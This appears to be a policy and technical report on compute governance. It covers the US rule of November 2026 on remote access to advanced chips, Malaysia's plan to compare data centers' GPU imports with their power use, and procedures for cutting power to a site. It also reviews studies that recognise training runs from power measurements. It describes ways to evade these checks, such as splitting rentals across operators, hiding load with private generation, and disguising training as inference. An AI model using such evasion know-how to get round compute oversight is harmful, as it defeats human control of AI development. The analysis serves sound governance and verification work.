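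Approval depended on much more than the number of chips. According to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2024), four federal agencies reviewed each applicant's export record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its plans for controlling the technology, and whether it would accept on-site checks by US officials. The host government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use, so a company could not qualify on its own.

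The duties continued after approval. Capacity, a trade publication on digital infrastructure, lists periodic reports to BIS, on-site inspections, round-the-clock monitoring and strict access controls. Applicants also needed a cybersecurity plan that followed US government standards. The reports and the programme's inventory logs gave BIS close to a current count of the chips at an approved site.

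In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, reorganised the programme as part of a worldwide licensing system. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A national approval let a company build data centers in specified locations up to a specified scale. A universal approval, open only to companies from the United States and certain allies, let a company build in most of the world without applying again.

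BIS split the programme because one data center can involve several companies. One may own the building, another the servers, and a third may control who logs in. For universal approvals, the government therefore measured capacity across the whole corporate group. The regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, as they stood in August 2026, allowed certain approved companies to place at most 25 percent of their computing power outside a set of favoured countries. The limit applied to aggregate TPP, the summed TPP of all the chips in a group. An approved company also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

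Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS abolished the data center authorization in November 2026, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The special conditions for data centers, including the inventory logs, ended with the authorization. The general Validated End-User programme remains, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS kept aggregate TPP but used it to measure something else.

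### The rule of November 2026

Before this rule, US controls treated buying chips and renting them differently. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that the licence requirement for chip exports depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. But renting computing power appeared to be lawful. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the rise of Malaysia and its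 neighbours as chip importers.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its section 744.24, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or five racks of 72 B200s each.

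The 12 million threshold applies to the capacity that a data center provides to covered companies, not to the size of the building. A small site that serves only these companies may therefore be above the threshold, while a huge site with no such customers is below it.

BIS applies a second test under an older provision, section 744.23. In its view, a licence is also necessary when a covered company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, which means that it uses more than half of the total computing power. Three hypothetical sites, each with one Chinese customer, show how the tests work together:

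| H100s at the site | H100s the customer can use | Aggregate TPP provided | Share of the site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 0.5% | Below both limits |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 1% | Above the 12 million limit |
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | 67% | Above the 50 percent limit |

Aggregate TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s stays below the threshold of 12 million TPP, yet could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at full speed. A customer that rents 800 for one day exceeds it but gets less than 1/300 of that computation. The threshold therefore restricts how fast a covered company can train a model more than whether it can train one.

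#### Changes of use after delivery

A facility can come under the rule without receiving new chips. Suppose a data center in Malaysia lawfully installs 5,000 H100s for local customers, then agrees a year later to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs permission before renting out the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it. Operators headquartered in the US are not exempt. National Law Review adds that exporters must warn recipients about this requirement when they supply the chips.

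An operator must therefore track how much capacity covered companies can use across all its customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this is likely to be difficult in practice. Physical inspection helps little because the racks look the same before and after the contract. The evidence is in rental agreements, access records and corporate ownership documents.

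#### Checks on customers

A chip seller must obtain information about how a data center that buys its chips screens its users, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

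The checks can extend to the customer's own customers. An unrestricted company might rent the chips and use them to train a model for a Chinese company, or supply that company with a model. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that such arrangements count as providing access "for" the Chinese company. The operator would then need to know what its customer sells and to whom, and a contract for computing time may not include that information.

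#### Recommender systems

The rule exempts data centers that give covered companies computing power exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank products, videos or advertisements for users. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not cover any system that generates new content.

The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow, because a single language-model job would end it. But chips used to rank videos can also train a language model, and BIS has to rely on the parties' own report of what they are doing unless it has some way to check the workload.

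#### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

A data center that already provides covered companies with a "significant volume of compute power" has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue serving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, so an operator that applies on time could still have to suspend service while it waits.

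The rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale says BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. That seems the most natural reading, but an operator just below the threshold can't be sure it is correct.

BIS says the older 50 percent test was always part of the law and has invited companies that broke it to disclose their violations. This position is hard to reconcile with the advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over cloud access, but Congress had not passed it. If a court decided that renting out computing power is not an export or transfer, BIS would still control the chips but could lose much of its control over their later use.

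#### Where the rule applies

Section 744.24 applies to data centers in any foreign country, but not to those in the United States. Chips installed in US data centers have not left the country, so the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents them remotely, as National Law Review points out. The rule pushes large Chinese customers away from foreign data centers that use US chips, but they can still buy the same service from data centers in Texas or Virginia.

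The rule also replaces the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones based on destination. Exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever will use them. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the shipments. An H100 bound for a Malaysian-owned data center would need a licence even if the site had no Chinese customers.

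### The thresholds in chips and megawatts

Proposals for international agreements also set capacity thresholds, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare several. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, each propose two thresholds. Clusters above the lower one would need a licence, and clusters above the upper one would be prohibited.

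The table converts these thresholds and the US ones into numbers of H100s. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion operations per second per H100, and 1 kW of facility power per H100.

| Source of threshold | Stated threshold | Consequence | H100s | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Monitoring | 16 | 0.016 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, lower | 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence | 101 | 0.1 MW |
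| US rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Export licence | 758 | 0.76 MW |
| Aguirre, lower | 10^18 FLOP/s | Licence | 1,010 | 1 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, upper | 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition | 10,100 | 10 MW |
| Aguirre, upper | 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition | 101,000 | 100 MW |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | Reporting | 101,000 | 100 MW |

For the 2026 rule, the figures describe only the part of a data center that serves covered companies. The other rows describe whole clusters.

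The power figures are rough. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers, which at their rated maximum of 10.2 kW each would draw 0.97 MW before cooling. With a PUE of 1.4, the total would be nearly 1.4 MW. Five racks of newer B200s, at a little over 100 kW each, would draw less, about 0.7 MW with the same overhead.

Changing the number format has a larger effect. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic halves every H100 count derived from a FLOP/s threshold. The problem is worse with newer chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, equivalent to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 9,000 trillion 4-bit ones. A limit of 10^20 operations per second could therefore mean 44,000 B200s if counted in 16-bit operations, or 11,000 if counted in 4-bit ones. The 2026 limit is 334 B200s in either format.

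The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 6,000, which greatly changes how many people a rule affects. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most of these do ordinary computing, but a verifier looking for clusters would have to consider many more buildings at Miotti's lower threshold than at his upper one.

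The 2026 rule also changes US practice. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW, according to National Law Review. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new figure is less than half of that allowance, though it measures access rather than shipments to a buyer. A data center of that size is far too small for outside observers to find reliably, so BIS depends on sellers and operators to report the relevant sites.

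### Training across distant sites

The 2023 definition treated a fast local network as the defining feature of a training cluster, and ordinary training does need one. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. A full set of updates to them is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, and takes 16 seconds to send over a 100 Gbit/s link. If the computing for each training step takes 10 seconds, two sites that exchange full updates after every step will spend most of their time waiting.

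In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of this traffic. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups exchange and combine their changes. In tests on small language models, eight groups matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example above, the groups would exchange changes every 500 steps, or once every 5,000 seconds. Average traffic would fall to 0.32 Gbit/s, which a commercial internet connection can carry.

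The same line of research produced Streaming DiLoCo in January 2025. It sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the sites no longer need a very fast link to handle short bursts of data. Later that year the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by refining an existing one on computers around the world. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Machines can generate the attempts separately, which makes reinforcement learning easier to distribute than training from scratch.

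In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers reported that they had trained the 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the internet, using about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 required, so the result does not show that anyone can train a leading model this way. But it is well above the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor training runs, and about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which it would prohibit them. An agreement that strict can't rely on a single-site definition.

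Large companies can also build fast connections between distant sites. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network so that they could work on the same jobs. Under the 2023 definition, the two sites would count separately no matter how fast the link was.

If a run used eight distant sites with 15,000 H100s each, the sites would together exceed 10^20 operations per second, but none would have been reportable under the order because each would reach only about 1.5 × 10^19. A drafter who kept the single-site condition would have to lower the threshold to that level to include them, which would also bring in many sites that had no part in any such run.

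The 2026 rule addresses this by counting access through "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital network connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. WilmerHale quotes the rule's phrase for this, "as a unified whole". National Law Review quotes the definition as including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", and the published descriptions mention no minimum connection speed or maximum distance between sites. If one operator ran all eight sites and let a Chinese company use them for a single training run, their capacity would count together, even if the operator divided the chips among more buildings.

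The fix works less well when the sites have different operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers, using less than half of each one's capacity. Each data center would provide 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit. Together, the 7,000 H100s would have nearly the capacity of the cluster that probably trained GPT-4. The company could train one model on all of them with a low-communication method.

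It is unclear whether this arrangement would make the ten sites "linked". BIS could argue that they share a workload. The operators could answer that the customer had connected its own jobs over the public internet, while the facilities did not share resources or balance work between them. Even if BIS were right, the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and each operator would see only its own part of the run. The customer checks cover who owns a customer, so they would not reveal where else it rents chips.

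The definition could also cover too much. Most large cloud companies connect their sites and copy data between them, so BIS might treat a provider's whole foreign network as one data center. If 30 of its sites each provided 30 H100s to a different Chinese company, the total would be 900 H100s, or 14.2 million TPP, though no customer would have enough computing power for a large training run. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add separate customers together. Adding them would catch a company that divides its rental among several subsidiaries, but would also burden providers with many small, unrelated Chinese customers.

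When the definition misses a case, BIS can still notify a company individually that it needs a licence for specified items, even if the company had no reason to suspect a prohibited use. BIS could send such notices to all ten operators in the example, but it would first have to discover that their separate customers were training the same model.

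## Electricity supply: estimating chip numbers and cutting power

Electricity records offer a partial check on what sellers and operators report about chips. A site can't run more chips than its electricity supply can power, and the utility usually keeps its own record of how much it delivers. A government can also cut the supply, which stops the chips without the chipmaker's help.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

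On 12 November 2026, a week before the US remote-access rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan to make data centers disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. Operators would also have to identify themselves, their locations and their largest cloud customers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that Johari acknowledged some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Malaysia has required permits for exporting US AI chips since July 2025. Smugglers, however, don't apply for permits.

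Malaysia was already preparing a data center law, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill. In October, Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) described the bill as a response to concerns about energy and water. The government expects to put it before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

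Later in November, Johari said that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. This does little to weaken a check for smuggling, since a site that declares 20,000 controlled chips but uses far too little power to run them is as suspicious as before. But it weakens the check for hidden chips, because an operator whose site draws too much power can attribute the excess to chips it need not declare, which could include Huawei's. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that a 384-chip Huawei system draws nearly 600 kW, about four times as much as a 72-chip Nvidia rack, for nearly twice the computing capacity.

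The plan must also account for data centers whose tenants own the chips. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that Speedmatrix, which Malaysian authorities are investigating, was a tenant that brought in its own servers. YTL Power, which owns data centers in Johor, says it provided customers there with space, power, cooling and connectivity. Such a landlord may know how much power each tenant uses but not what equipment the tenant runs. The government would therefore need to compare each tenant's imports with that tenant's electricity use, because one tenant's heavy use could mask another's missing chips in the building's total.

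### From megawatts to chips

Tom's Hardware argues that power consumption alone cannot give an accurate chip count. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power. An outsider also may not know what else is in the servers or how much power goes to cooling.

A site with an average draw of 20 MW shows how much this matters. The estimate is:

number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip × load)

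Power per chip here means the full-load power of all the computing equipment, including ordinary processors, memory and networking but not cooling, divided by the number of AI chips. Load is the fraction of full-load power that the equipment draws on average.

Suppose the verifier knows only that the PUE is between 1.1 and 1.4, the power per chip between 1.0 and 1.5 kW, and the load between 60 and 100 percent. The highest values give the smallest count, 20,000 kW ÷ (1.4 × 1.5 kW × 1.0), or about 9,500 chips. The lowest values give the largest, 20,000 kW ÷ (1.1 × 1.0 kW × 0.6), or about 30,300. The criticism is therefore correct for a verifier who has only the meter reading and general knowledge.

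Each additional fact narrows the range:

| What the verifier knows | Chips consistent with 20 MW |
|---|---|
| Only the general ranges | 9,500–30,300 |
| The PUE is 1.25 | 10,700–26,700 |
| The chips are also all H100s, at 1.275 kW each | 12,500–20,900 |
| The average load was also 75 to 85 percent | 14,800–16,700 |

The PUE is the easiest of these to establish, because a second meter on the supply to the racks can measure the computing equipment's power separately. A value of 1.25 is plausible, since an Nvidia executive in TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* puts the share lost to cooling, distribution and conversion at 20 percent. The chip model, which import documents or an inspection can establish, makes a large difference to the estimate. Nvidia's documentation for a newer 72-chip rack, the GB300, gives a maximum of 142 kW, according to International Business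 Times UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. That is almost 2 kW per chip, above the range in the example. With a PUE of 1.4, a 20 MW site full of these racks could hold as few as 7,200 chips.

Load is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what customers do, and the detailed logs belong to the operator. A verifier could do without the logs by supervising a test in which the operator runs the same demanding program on every chip for a few minutes. If a tenth of the chips were missing, the racks would draw about a tenth less power than expected. An operator could cheat by plugging in load banks, which are large electric heaters used to test power systems, so the verifier would also have to check that the chips had done the work.

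Even the narrowest range in the table could hide nearly 2,000 unaccounted-for H100s, more than twice as many as the US remote-access threshold allows. Comparing a site's power use with its own past use can be more accurate, because the building and chip model usually stay the same. A sudden, lasting drop in peak power would justify a visit, although the operator might only have lost a customer.

### Discrepancies that a wide range still exposes

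Under Malaysia's plan, officials would check whether electricity data and import figures are consistent, so they would not need an exact chip count from the electricity data.

Suppose the operator of the 20 MW site declares 40,000 chips. Even with the most favourable assumptions, running them would take 40,000 × 1.0 × 1.1 × 0.6, or 26.4 MW, so at least 9,700 of the chips must be somewhere else, switched off or running at an unusually low load. If the operator instead declares 5,000 chips, those chips would need at most 10.5 MW, so at least 9.5 MW must be going to other equipment or undeclared chips. Any declaration between about 9,500 and 30,300 chips would be consistent with 20 MW. An operator could therefore import 20,000 chips, sell half of them and still declare a number that fits the site's power use.

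US officials have noticed a large discrepancy of this kind. Speedmatrix's parent, the Singapore-based AI chip rental company Megaspeed, had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that officials saw a mismatch between these imports and the capacity of the data centers Megaspeed had disclosed.

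Running all 136,000 chips at full load would take about 150 MW, assuming 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.1. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed had 68.4 MW reserved at one Malaysian site, enough for at most 68,000 chips even if none of it went to cooling. Megaspeed had other sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, so this doesn't show where the remaining chips were. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Nvidia says it inspected the sites and accounted for every chip, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

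In late 2024, US inspectors at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia reportedly found servers still sealed in shipping crates when they were supposed to be running. Crated servers draw no power, so electricity data could have raised suspicion without a visit. But inspectors could not have told from that data whether the servers were going to be smuggled elsewhere or were waiting for a grid connection.

Companies now commonly wait for power to run their chips. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, describes "dark GPUs", chips that companies have bought but cannot switch on or fully use. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth every month after that, and it kept some of the equipment in warehouses until its data centers had enough electricity. If a regulator treated all power use below what a buyer's chips would need as evidence of smuggling,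 it would accuse many honest buyers. It could instead ask where the unused chips are stored and send someone to count them.

The regulator must also base its estimate on the power data centers actually draw rather than the maximum they declare. In June 2025, Malaysia's data centers drew 603 MW, 47 percent of the 1,276 MW they had declared as their maximum demand, according to w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). An estimate based on declared demand would have been more than twice the actual number of running chips. Figures that include planned data centers are even less useful. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* puts the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 MW, but only about 55 of them were operating in November 2026.

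Malaysia also intends to make operators pay for all the capacity they reserve. An operator that reserved 100 MW and used 50 MW would pay for all 100. The charge is meant to stop companies from hoarding grid capacity, but it would also bring reservations closer to actual use and raise the cost of making a data center look busier than it is.

### Records and powers created for energy reasons

Energy regulators already collect some of this information. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. That corresponds to about 390 H100s, so a site with the 758 H100s that would exceed the US remote-access limit is above the threshold. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

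The reports include total energy use and the energy used by computing equipment, from which an AI regulator could calculate the PUE, but they omit the number and model of accelerators. Annual totals also don't show how use changed during the year. A site that drew 30 MW for six months and 10 MW for the next six would report the same energy use as one that drew a steady 20 MW. The European Commission publishes only aggregate figures and keeps individual sites' reports confidential, so an AI regulator would need legal permission to see them.

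Texas has gone further by preparing to disconnect large users. Under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, sites with a demand of at least 75 MW that connect to the grid after that year must have equipment that lets the utility curtail their load in an emergency. The state's grid operator can also tell certain large sites to switch to their backup generators before resorting to wider blackouts. The law creates a tested way to reduce a site's grid supply, but it is meant for grid emergencies, and a utility could not rely on it to punish an unlicensed training run. The 75 MW threshold also excludes sites with fewer than roughly 47,000 H100s.

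Many grid operators can reduce supply by contract. Song and colleagues found that all nine operators they compared had introduced or were considering agreements under which data centers accept interruptions, or schemes that pay them to use less power. These arrangements normally let the data center choose which jobs to stop. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that computing time for interruptible work, such as the first stage of training a model, is worth less than a tenth as much per megawatt-hour as time promised to customers on demand. An ordinary company would therefore pause training first. A company determined to finish a forbidden run could instead stop serving customers, so halving a site's power doesn't guarantee that the run will stop.

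Governments have the most control before a site opens. Fortune (2025) reported that a data center Digital Realty applied to build in Santa Clara, California, in 2019 was still an empty shell about six years later, waiting for full power. By the time of Song and colleagues' survey, grid operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped accepting new applications. Such a pause limits where new computing capacity can go but does not affect chips already running. If it covers all large users, it also delays hospitals and factories.

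### How to shut down a site

An operator can cut the power by opening a circuit breaker, a switch designed to interrupt a large current safely. The breaker can be at the site's substation, on the supply to one hall, or at a single rack. The table's example is a site with 12,500 H100s in ten equal halls, which would draw about 20 MW in total at full load.

| Where the cut occurs | H100s stopped | What else stops | Effect of backup power |
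|---|---|---|---|
| Site substation | 12,500 | Cooling, lighting, security systems and every tenant's work | Keeps the site running unless someone disables it |
| One hall, between the batteries and the racks | 1,250 | All other computing in the hall | None, unless the racks contain batteries |
| One rack | 32 | Other jobs on those chips | None, unless the rack contains batteries |

Opening the main breaker at the substation doesn't immediately stop anything, because the batteries and generators take over as they would in a blackout. A complete shutdown therefore takes several steps:

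1. The operator saves unfinished work and shuts down the computers, if there is time.
2. Engineers prevent the backup generators from starting.
3. They open the breakers on every grid connection, since a large site usually has more than one.
4. The batteries run down, usually within minutes.
5. An inspector locks the breakers open and seals them.

If the cooling stops before the batteries are empty, the chips can overheat, although most will switch themselves off first. The inspector's cameras and meters need a separate power source, or they will stop recording just when the operator has a reason to move the chips.

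A sudden cut can also disturb the grid. Song and colleagues describe large frequency and voltage swings after data centers disconnected or reconnected. Alberta's grid operator therefore limits changes in a large load to 10 MW per minute, and Denmark's limits them to 60 MW per minute. The 20 MW site could shut down within two minutes under either limit. A 1,000 MW site would need 100 minutes in Alberta or about 17 in Denmark, unless the authorities decided that stopping it faster was worth the disturbance.

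Cutting power inside the building is more precise and bypasses most of the backup equipment. But racks commonly have two supplies so that one can fail without stopping work, and engineers must disconnect both. They also have to identify the racks running the prohibited job. The electrical equipment doesn't record this, so they need the job scheduler's records or other evidence, such as patterns in power use. If they cut power to only one of those racks, the run may stop briefly and then resume from its last saved state on spare chips.

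A power cut is also reversible. The partly trained model remains in storage, and the operator could move the chips to another site. For more than a short interruption, the verifier would have to guard or remove the hardware as well as lock the power switches. Off-switches inside the chips could in principle still work after the chips were moved.

### Backup generators and private power plants

Diesel generators can keep a data centre running after its grid power is cut, for as long as they have fuel. At about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a 20 MW site burns roughly 120,000 litres a day, which takes several tanker trucks to deliver. Sites often store enough for a day or two. A government that could not get into the building could still stop fuel deliveries at the gate, but a training run close to completion might finish before the tanks were empty.

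A private power plant is a more lasting problem because the site may not need the grid at all. Grid shortages are leading more operators to seek their own power supply. Around 100 data centers in the UK plan to build gas-fired power stations, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. Since December 2025, Ireland has required data centers of 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) or more to provide generation on site or nearby. Caixin Global's *Southeast Asia's AI data center boom has a power problem* (2026) reports that operators in the region are considering gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries.

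Malaysia's disclosure plan may conflict with its energy policy. On the day Johari announced the plan, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the government was discussing whether data center companies could build their own energy supply, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口*. A site that took 12 MW from the grid and generated 8 MW itself would appear in the national utility's records as a 12 MW site, and a chip estimate based on those records would be 40 percent too low. Batteries can also hide part of the load for a few hours. The disclosure rule would need to cover total consumption, with meters on the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection.

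Gas supplies can replace some of the lost evidence and control. A turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 50 MW of gas to generate 20 MW. A pipeline company normally measures the gas it delivers, and it can cut off the supply by closing a valve. The verifier would then need both a gas company and an electricity company to cooperate, and neither would have a complete record if the site used solar panels or a private gas well.

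### Whether to regulate transformers, switchgear and generators

Transformers look like a possible bottleneck because every large site connected to the grid depends on them, and average delivery times for large ones roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to figures that Song and colleagues cite. But homes, factories and railways also depend on transformers, so a licence requirement would mostly affect buyers with no connection to AI. Operators may also replace conventional transformers with solid-state ones, which do the same job with power electronics. Inspectors could easily count the few large transformers at a site and read their ratings, but a site with a spare for every transformer might have 40 MW of transformer capacity for a 20 MW load. Shutting off a transformer usually cuts power to everything downstream of it.

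Switchgear, the equipment that contains the breakers, is just as common outside AI and is less useful for estimating computing capacity. It is useful for cutting power, especially in the hall, where opening a breaker can stop the racks while the cooling plant and other halls keep running. A rule could require the operator to provide breakers that an inspector can lock, without restricting who may buy breakers.

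AI computing doesn't require backup generators, and hospitals have them too. The number of generators is a poor guide to how many chips a site holds, because operators install spares and plan for expansion. Governance should still cover them because an undeclared generator can keep a site running after the grid supply stops. The operator should have to declare every generator, battery and fuel supply, and show in a supervised test that inspectors can shut off all of them.

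## What power measurements reveal about the computation

The total power a site draws gives a rough count of its running chips, but does not show whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. More frequent measurements can show the difference, because training makes power rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Studies from 2026 used single chips and simulations of whole sites to test how well an outsider can recognise training. One study also calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a meter. The methods were good at recognising training but poor at measuring how much computation had run.

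### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each accelerator processes its own share of the data and exchanges results with the others after every step. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that none of them can start the next step until all have finished the current one. Thousands of chips therefore draw high power at the same time while they compute, then lower power while they communicate.

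Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a mathematical model of this cycle from published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent during communication. Real clusters vary more. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of large clusters may fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second.

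Even a 30 percent fall in the chips' power is large at the scale of a site. The site with 12,500 H100s from the previous section draws about 20 MW at full load. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, and the power supplies lose about a tenth of the electricity, so a 30 percent fall would reduce the site's draw by about 2.9 MW. If every chip dropped to its idle level of about 100 watts, the reduction would be 8.3 MW.

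Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, normally has no such rhythm. The software handles requests in batches, generating one small piece of each answer per step. It adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Separate servers also do not wait for each other, so their power fluctuations partly cancel out. Independent fluctuations add up with the square root of the number of chips, so if 10,000 chips fluctuate independently by similar amounts, their combined fluctuation is only about 100 times that of one chip. If the chips rise and fall together, the combined fluctuation is 10,000 times that of one chip.

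### Probes on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether the current supplied to a chip reveals what the chip is doing. They clamped a probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cable. Unlike the chip's built-in power readings, its measurements do not pass through software the operator controls.

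Researchers made 930 five-second power recordings of 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. The models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. A classifier built to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. A classifier that always answered "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

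A chip working alone has no communication phase, so the classifier had to use a different signal. The clearest was the optimizer update, the stage at the end of a training step when the chip applies the calculated adjustments to the model. Memory speed probably limits this stage, so the chip draws less power than it does during the calculations. Inference has no such stage because it leaves the model unchanged.

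The probe sampled much faster than it needed to. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 samples per second, the classifier was still right 95 percent of the time, although accuracy dipped to 92 percent at one rate in between. A more important gap is that they recorded inference only while the model read the prompt, not while it generated the answer.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. To test each disguise, they gave the classifier examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of recordings for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule that searched for the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 percent. The rule caused no false alarms on the recordings used to tune it but caused some on others.

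Disguising a training run reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At the upper end, a run that would normally take a month would take more than three. Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four disguises, however, and a determined operator might find one that slows training less.

#### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does it. A program compares later measurements with this recording and raises an alarm when they look different. To avoid an alarm, hidden work has to resemble the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

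Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and idling. On the test day, he inserted 192 training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, into declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the program detected all of the other 188. In 47 of those, an alarm was already on when training began. In the remaining 141, the median delay between the start of training and the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

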